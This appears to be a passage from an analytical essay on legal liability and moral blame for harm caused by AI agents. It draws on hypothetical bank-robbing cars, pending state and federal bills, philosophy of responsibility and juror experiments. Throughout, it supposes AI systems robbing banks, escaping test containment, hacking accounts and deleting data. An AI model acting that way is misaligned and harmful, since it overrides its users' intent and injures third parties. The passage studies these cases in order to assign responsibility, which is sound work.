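Rhode Island legislators have considered a bill that would make developers pay for harm however careful they had been. Gilrein (2026), writing for the technology trade group TechNet, objects that this removes the incentive to invest in safety. But in the earlier fleet example, a strictly liable maker would pay for the banks' $10 million a year in robbery losses if it left the skill in, and would pay $2 million to leave it out, so it would have as much reason to be careful as under negligence.

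Negligence and strict liability differ in who pays for the harm that remains after reasonable care. Suppose the surprise car's maker has made every improvement worth its cost, and its fleet still commits four robberies a year, costing banks $200,000. The banks bear that loss under negligence, but the maker bears it under strict liability and so has a reason to look for improvements nobody has thought of yet. The maker also gains nothing by avoiding tests that might reveal a problem, because it pays whether or not it knew.

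A more serious worry is that users and victims may take less care. A driver who knows that the maker always pays may ignore the warnings, and a bank may spend less on locks. Courts can deal with this by reducing a careless bank's claim and making a careless driver pay a share. The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) adds that the original developer can see and control little of how others use its model. This is a good point about a model that anyone can download and alter, but it is weak when an agent runs on the maker's own servers.

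### Useful work that stops

Gilrein also objects that courts usually reserve strict liability for inherently dangerous activities, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology. The economic version of this objection is that makers would pay for all the harm but collect only part of the benefit. Suppose security tests with the tester's car are worth a total of $12 million a year, of which the maker keeps $3 million, and accidents cost outsiders $5 million. Under strict liability, the maker would lose $2 million a year and close the business, even though the tests do $7 million more good than harm.

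This can happen, and it is probably the best argument against strict liability for security research. But the accidents cost $5 million under any rule, and under a negligence rule a careful maker's victims pay for them. If the tests benefit everyone, a government could subsidise them. Rose (2026), a Rhode Island privacy campaigner, thinks the industry's newness is a reason to hold it to account rather than spare it.

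### Insurance and companies that can't pay

Strict liability does little when the maker cannot pay for the harm. A carmaker with $1 million in assets can lose only $1 million, even if its cars steal $10 million, so it would not spend $2 million to remove the skill. Compulsory insurance partly solves this, as it does for drivers, because an insurer that expects to pay $10 million will charge at least that much or insist on the fix. According to a Harvard College (2026) talk notice, Weil's framework includes insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities.

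Ordinary losses look insurable. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI harm seen so far. For a narrow set of catastrophes, the paper favours strict, limited and exclusive liability. Many countries apply this rule to nuclear power: only the plant's operator pays, no proof of fault is needed, and the law caps the amount. A cap makes the risk easier to insure but leaves victims or taxpayers to bear any losses above it, which worries Weil.

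Insurers may also find the risks of AI harder to price than those of older dangers. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out that dynamite does harm within predictable limits, while an AI system can go wrong in ways that surprise experts even after its developer has taken every available precaution. This strengthens the argument for strict liability, since care isn't enough to prevent harm, but it also makes the insurance that strict liability relies on more expensive. The paper also mentions a compromise in which the government certifies AI systems and strict liability applies only to uncertified ones. That would reward makers for passing the certification test, so the value of the compromise would depend heavily on how good the test was.

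### Two state bills

Victoria Gu, a Rhode Island state senator, told What's Up Newp (2025) that her 2025 bill was meant to deal with AI that "does something harmful that the user never intended". The bank-robbing car fits that description almost exactly. The most detailed bills of this kind are the New York State Assembly's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), A8833, and the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), H8052.

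| | New York, A8833 | Rhode Island, H8052 |
|---|---|---|
| Who would pay | Whoever first trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, costing over $100 million | Whoever trained or fine-tuned the system |
| Who could claim | People who weren't using the model | Anyone injured |
| What the system must have done | Something that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if a sane adult did it | The same |
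| What must be true of the user and any company that modified the system | They didn't intend it and couldn't reasonably have anticipated it | They didn't intend it and their negligence didn't cause it |
| If the system met the standard of care for a human doing the same job | The maker has a defence to strict liability | The maker has a defence to all liability |

Both bills let a court presume that the system had whatever mental state a person acting the same way would have had. The maker can rebut the presumption, but not by arguing that machines have no mental states.

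If the driver is unaware, the makers of the robber car and the surprise car would both have to pay under either bill, provided New York's size threshold is met. A chauffeur who robbed a bank on the way to a cash machine would commit a crime and breach any standard of care for chauffeurs. The bills change the outcome mainly for the surprise car, whose maker might otherwise win. If the driver hopes for a robbery, neither bill applies and the bank has to rely on existing law.

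Under New York's wording, the maker's strict liability could disappear just as the danger became obvious, because any driver could reasonably have anticipated a robbery once news reports had made them famous. Similarly, if the maker counts as the user during its own tests, it could avoid strict liability for the escaped car by showing that it should have foreseen the escape, although showing this would hurt its defense against a negligence claim.

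Although Rhode Island's bill is meant to help victims, it could take away claims they have now, because its defences also block claims "under the common law or existing statutes". Suppose an AI system did no worse than a careful human would have done, but a safer design was available. Its victim might have a good product liability claim today and none under the bill.

Neither bill had passed as of its last recorded action. New York's went to the Assembly's science and technology committee on 9 June 2025. Rhode Island's, which followed a 2025 bill from the same lead sponsor, went to the House Judiciary Committee on 27 February 2026 and received written testimony in March. LegiPlex's *Rhode Island House Bill H8052* (2026) lists no action after the bill's introduction. PolicyRisk's *An act relating to liability standards for developers and deployers* lists another liability bill, in Vermont,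 as in committee.

### Proposals in Congress and Europe

The most ambitious federal proposal is the SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and one Republican in the House of Representatives. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that its discussion draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Both the robber car and the escaped car fit that description. They don't say whether a developer could defend itself by proving that it took care, which is the difference between strict liability and a clearer form of negligence. They report that most of the measures would take 18 months to start.

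The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), stresses civil penalties and emergency powers. It calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states, so state bills like New York's could go further.

Senator Josh Hawley's bill takes a fault-based approach. It would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). It would probably cover the robber car but not the surprise car. At the hearing covered in that article, the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy have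 since introduced the bill, which covers both criminal and civil liability for hacking. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan circulated a draft "CLAIM Act" in October that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

The Trump administration also favors liability, but under existing law. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks think current liability law would work better than new rules. Legal experts told her that there are few precedents on who pays for the harm a rogue agent does or how careful its developer has to be. Under existing law, the first victims would therefore have to pay for the lawsuits that settle those questions.

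The European Union withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which was separate from the new directive on defective products. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for legislation after the agent incidents, including harm done during testing and before any sale. The product directive probably doesn't cover such harm, so a victim of the escaped car in Europe would depend on national law.

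## Moral responsibility and the gap argument

A court can make a careful company pay for harm, as one made the circus pay for its frightened elephant, without anyone thinking worse of the company. But blaming the carmaker means holding the robbery against the people who made the car. Philosophers mostly agree that this is fair only if those people met the two usual conditions, control and knowledge (also called awareness).

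Fischer and Tognazzini (2009), in *The Truth about Tracing*, explain the two conditions through the excuse that goes with each. A kleptomaniac who literally cannot resist the urge to steal can say "I couldn't help it". A friend who mentions a surprise party to the guest of honour, because nobody told him it was a surprise, can say that he didn't know and had no reason to know. The unaware driver has the friend's excuse. The maker of the robber car might try to claim the kleptomaniac's excuse, since the company no longer decides what a car does once it is on the road.

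### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, turned that excuse into a general argument about machines that learn:

1. We can fairly hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts.
2. The user of an ordinary machine has that control, because the manual describes what the machine will do. When the machine does something else, its manufacturer is responsible.
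3. A learning machine changes its own behaviour, so neither its user nor its manufacturer can predict or control everything it does.
4. So for some of the harm it does, there is nobody we can fairly hold responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had altered its own settings since it was new. The delay wasn't a flaw in the usual sense either, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias thinks society depends too heavily on such machines to give them up, so it has to find a way to deal with the responsibility gap.

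In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) reaches a similar conclusion about weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The more autonomous the aircraft, the more it can make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their adult children do. The commanding officer ordered the mission but didn't pick the target. Punishing the aircraft would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that moved us, and Sparrow doubts a machine ever will. Since he holds that somebody must be answerable for deaths in war, he concludes that armies shouldn't use such weapons.

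*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a handbook chapter, overstates Matthias's and Sparrow's views in saying that both think nobody is responsible when a self-driving car hits someone. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might still be responsible for selling learning lifts without advertising their dangers, and Sparrow makes an exception for negligent design. On the plainest reading of the story, the robber car's maker falls under both exceptions.

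### Whether the surprise car leaves a gap

The gap argument is strongest in the case of the surprise car. Suppose its maker tested it thoroughly, and it picked up the habit of robbing banks from months of errands. The driver had no idea, the maker had no way of finding out, and the car isn't something we can sensibly blame, so it seems that nobody deserves blame for the robbery.

It is less clear that this is a new problem. Matthias himself mentions a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars and loses it in a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay. Nobody is to blame and society bears the loss, but this doesn't undermine morality. The surprise car differs mainly in that a company chose to sell a machine that could fail this way. Somebody controlled that choice, so we can ask whether it was reasonable.

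Krook applies the gap argument to AI agents, pointing out that users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over what an agent does. But we blame people for lighting a bonfire next to a barn, even though nobody has complete control of a bonfire. Porter's thesis on unforeseen harm from autonomous systems traces responsibility to the people who decided to delegate to the system, even though they gave up control and knowledge afterwards. Whether they also deserve blame depends on whether their purpose justified delegating. So if the surprise car's maker is blameless, it is because the company took care over that decision, and a company that took less care doesn't have the same excuse.

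Matthias would object that a maker may know how often its machines fail and still be unable to foresee any particular failure. He dismisses such statistics because they don't guarantee that a machine will make no errors. But a maker doesn't need that guarantee to decide whether to sell a machine, just as the supermarket poisoner doesn't need to know who the victim will be to do wrong.

The gap argument fits the robber car much less well. Matthias worries most about machines that keep learning in use, because their surroundings increasingly shape what they do and their makers have less influence. The robber car learned to rob in training, before it was sold, and its maker chose what to reward. Matthias is right that a finished neural network is hard to inspect, so the company couldn't simply find the habit by examining the car's software, but it could have found it by testing the car on simulated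 errands.

### Tracing blame back to the gym

The robber car's maker had no control over the car on the afternoon of the robbery. A driver who is too drunk to react to a pedestrian also lacks control, but we blame him because he chose to get drunk. Philosophers call this tracing. Someone can deserve blame for an act beyond their control if an earlier free choice led to it and they should have known at the time that it might. The carmaker freely chose to run the gym and to sell the car to families, and it had the gym's records by the time of the sale.

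Philosophers developed tracing for cases involving one person at two times, such as someone who is sober at a party and later drives drunk. In the carmaker's case, something the company made robs the bank, so the robbery is a consequence of what the company did rather than a later act of its own. This probably makes the case for blame simpler, since people are generally responsible for the foreseeable results of careless choices.

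Agule (2016), in *Resisting Tracing's Siren Song*, reports an argument by Matt King and others that we can blame drunk drivers for taking an unreasonable risk by getting drunk, and for what foreseeably followed, without a special tracing principle. Agule adds that tracing gives the wrong answer about Odysseus, who deliberately incapacitated himself to sail safely past the Sirens. Tracing would expose him to blame for any wrong he did in that state, since he entered it freely and could have foreseen the risk. Agule thinks he would have been "unlucky but not blameworthy", because he had a good reason for incapacitating himself.

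If a company tests the bank-robbing skill under excellent containment and the car escapes anyway, the company is in Odysseus's position. It chose freely, knew an escape was possible, and had a decent reason. Unlike a simple tracing rule, Agule's approach excuses this company, which seems a good reason to prefer it. Neither approach excuses the robber car's maker, because its reason for running the gym was not a reason to sell the resulting car to families.

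### How much the maker had to foresee

Vargas (2005), in *The Trouble with Tracing*, argues that many cases that seem to call for tracing fail the awareness condition. Fischer and Tognazzini retell his example of Jeff, who sets out at 15 to become a jerk because jerks seem to do well with girls. He succeeds, and he stays that way. In middle age, as a manager, he lays off a group of employees with appalling rudeness and without a second thought. We blame him, although at 15 he couldn't have foreseen the layoffs. Vargas concludes that we have to give up tracing, refine the awareness condition, or accept that people are responsible less often than we suppose.

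Fischer and Tognazzini reply that Jeff needed to foresee only that he would treat some people badly because of the character he was giving himself. Nobody who gets drunk knows exactly what they will do later, either. How much a carmaker could foresee also depends on how broadly we describe the outcome.

| Outcome | Could the robber car's maker have foreseen it? | Could the surprise car's maker? |
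|---|---|---|
| This car robs this branch on this day | No | No |
| Some car robs some bank for a driver who wants cash | Yes | Probably not |
| Some car harms somebody | Yes | Yes |

Anyone can foresee that some car will harm somebody. If foreseeing harm under such a broad description were enough for blame, every carmaker would be to blame for every accident, and parents would be to blame for nearly everything their children did. Fischer and Tognazzini's answer avoids this only because it requires the bad treatment to come from the trait that Jeff chose. Unlike the surprise car's maker, the robber car's maker chose a trait that leads to robbery.

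Vargas also suggests a version in which Jeff thinks he is learning to be "cool" and doesn't see the bad side. Fischer and Tognazzini doubt that this excuses Jeff, since he should still have expected that he might treat people badly. The same reasoning should apply to a carmaker that thinks of its gym as "security testing". The carmaker has less excuse than Jeff, because it employs engineers and he was 15.

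### Teaching people and training machines

Hardly anyone blames the organisers of a hacking competition when a contestant later breaks into a bank. The carmaker could say that it likewise taught a dangerous skill for a good purpose, and that the system misused it. To explain why we might still judge the carmaker differently, people usually point to the contestant's free choice, the control a maker keeps over its machine, or the profit the maker earns from copies.

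The most natural explanation for the difference is that the contestant chooses freely. Sparrow holds that when someone acts autonomously, nobody else is responsible for the act, but this is too strong as a general rule. If a contestant tells the organisers that he plans to rob his bank and they coach him anyway, they are to blame even though he chooses freely. A contestant's freedom matters more because a teacher can normally rely on him to use it well. Contestants already have a conscience and a fear of prison, neither of which the organisers supplied, so the organisers can reasonably expect most of them to stay honest. The car has nothing similar to restrain it, and if its maker doesn't teach it about consent, probably nobody will.

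Sparrow also compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Commanders don't fully control child soldiers, who make their own decisions but can't grasp the moral weight of what they do. He thinks this makes it hard to say who is responsible for the killing. Yet most people would surely blame a commander more for arming a ten-year-old than for arming an adult, because the child is a worse judge of when to shoot. A teacher has to be more careful when the pupil's judgement is unreliable, and in this respect the robber car is much more like the child than the contestant.

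The maker's remaining control explains less. A company that can update its cars has a duty to fix the whole fleet after the first robbery, which competition organisers lack. But if the company sells the robber car with no connection to its servers, it has no more control over the car than the organisers have over a former contestant, and selling the car looks worse, if anything. The sale is therefore wrong whether or not the maker keeps control, though keeping control gives it a second chance to do the right thing.

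In the August discussion, the commenter who stressed free will added that AI companies release their tools to the public and profit from them. Profit alone can't be the difference, since high entry fees wouldn't make a competition's organisers guilty of its contestants' crimes, and giving the robber car away wouldn't excuse its maker. Copying matters more, because each contestant decides separately whether to turn to crime, while the cars all share one habit and every car on the road repeats any mistake made in training. This makes the mistake more serious, but a company that built a single robber car and sold it at cost would still have done wrong.

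The main difference seems to be the contestant's free choice, because it gives the organisers grounds for trust. A carmaker could gain similar grounds for trusting its car by teaching it when not to rob a bank and then checking that it had retained the lesson.

### Blame inside a large company

"The maker" may be thousands of people. One engineer builds the simulated banks, another writes the grader, and the sales team finds the customers. Weigend says a robot's harmful act can't always be traced to an individual's fault, both because work is divided this way and because robots learn. Software agents can involve still more people. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) points out that security-testing agents may rely on opaque models from other suppliers, which makes it harder to establish who is accountable. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that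 responsibility for AI agents may become "so diffuse as to lose its bite", and mentions the case of an agent that keeps running after its owner has died.

Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and it covers two different situations. In the first, somebody is to blame, but outsiders can't find out who did what. In the second, everyone played a small part that looked reasonable, and nobody did anything bad enough to deserve much blame. The robber car's maker would struggle to claim that it was in the second situation. People who work on a project called BankRobberGym can't easily claim ignorance, and somebody approved the sale to families.

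Each person's blame doesn't shrink because others share it. If ten engineers know that the car will rob strangers and any of them could stop the launch with a phone call, each is as much to blame as a single engineer would be. If nobody knew enough to see the danger, it makes sense to look at the managers who decided what each department would be told.

Blaming the company as a whole avoids having to identify the individuals at fault. Weigend reports the objection that fining a company really punishes its shareholders, creditors and employees, who can't be blamed for what its managers did. This is a fair objection to punishment, but a weaker one to making the company return the bank's money.

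### Two makers and one robbery

Suppose two companies train identical cars in identical gyms and sell them for errands. One company's car robs a bank, and the other company has had no trouble yet. Most people would blame the first company more, even though both companies acted the same way. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel named this puzzle moral luck in the 1970s.

The extra blame is hard to justify, because neither company controlled which of them the robbery would involve, and control is supposed to be a condition of blame. But if we blame the companies equally, we must also blame two equally drunk drivers equally when a child runs out in front of only one of them. Few people can blame the driver who hit no one as harshly as the one who killed a child.

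A sensible compromise is that the two companies acted equally badly but now owe different things. The unlucky company should return money and apologize. The lucky one doesn't have to do either, though it should recall its cars at once.

Luck also matters less as the fleets grow. If each company's cars make 100,000 trips to the bank, at an average of one robbery per 100,000 trips, there is about a 47% chance that exactly one company will have had a robbery. With fleets as large as the earlier one, both companies are practically certain to have had robberies, so a large carmaker can't expect to avoid harm by luck, as a drunk driver might.

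### How people divide the blame

Matthias says that holding people responsible for machines they can't control conflicts with our sense of justice. Researchers can test part of this claim by asking people who they think is to blame.

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) used a story much like the robber car. A user asks an AI system to make money, and it does so by hacking bank accounts. Fifty people rated each party's blame from 0 to 100, and the average was 78 for the AI and 45 for the user. The average gap between a person's two ratings was about two-thirds of the standard deviation of those gaps (an effect size of 0.66).

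In a second experiment, with about 160 people, those who read that the user had explicitly told the AI to hack the accounts blamed the user more (87) and the AI less (47), with an effect size of 0.96. A third experiment, with 160 people, swapped the roles. Participants blamed an AI that decided to hack banks after a vague request (74), but they blamed a human more for making the same decision after a vague request from an AI (94), with an effect size of 0.94.

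A fourth experiment added the developer, and 159 people took part. There were two versions:

- The developer's tests had shown that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, but the developer released it anyway to beat competitors. A malicious user then ordered the hack.
- The developer hadn't done proper security tests. An innocent user asked for money and went grocery shopping while the AI worked.

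Averaged over both versions, people blamed the developer more than the user or the AI. These differences were large by the usual convention (a partial eta squared of 0.14). Blame for the developer did not differ significantly between the versions, which suggests that people don't excuse a maker for failing to look. But the user's instruction also changed between the versions. In the one where the developer knew, the user was malicious and may have drawn some blame away from the developer.

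Both developers had also done something wrong, so people's readiness to blame them doesn't refute Matthias, whose argument is about makers who did nothing wrong. None of the experiments varied whether the developer had deliberately trained the AI to hack. An experiment that did would be easy to run, and would test the comparison between the robber car and the surprise car.

Carro and Lagnado also found that people blame one party less when the story contains more parties. When they divided the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a separate tool that carried it out, blame for the innocent user fell from 50 to 28. Participants rated each party on its own scale, with no fixed total to divide, yet they seem to have shared out blame as if there were one. A company that buys its parts from many suppliers could therefore receive less blame than it deserves.

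In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in accidents involving AI, such as a system that deleted a business's data. Of the 190 who passed a comprehension check, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault. The researchers then explained that an AI system can't legally bear fault and asked everyone to divide the fault again. In 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, at least some of the AI's share went to the user or the victim instead of the company that had deployed it.

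Much of that shift could be arithmetic, because removing one party raises everyone else's percentage. After allowing for this, Nguyen and colleagues still found extra blame on the user or the victim in 26 of 95 verdicts. One juror first gave the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. With the AI removed, the juror gave the victim 25%, the company 30% and the user 45%, so the company's share fell by 10 points when its own AI was no longer an option. Jurors who start by blaming the car could similarly end up blaming the driver who asked for cash, or even the bank.
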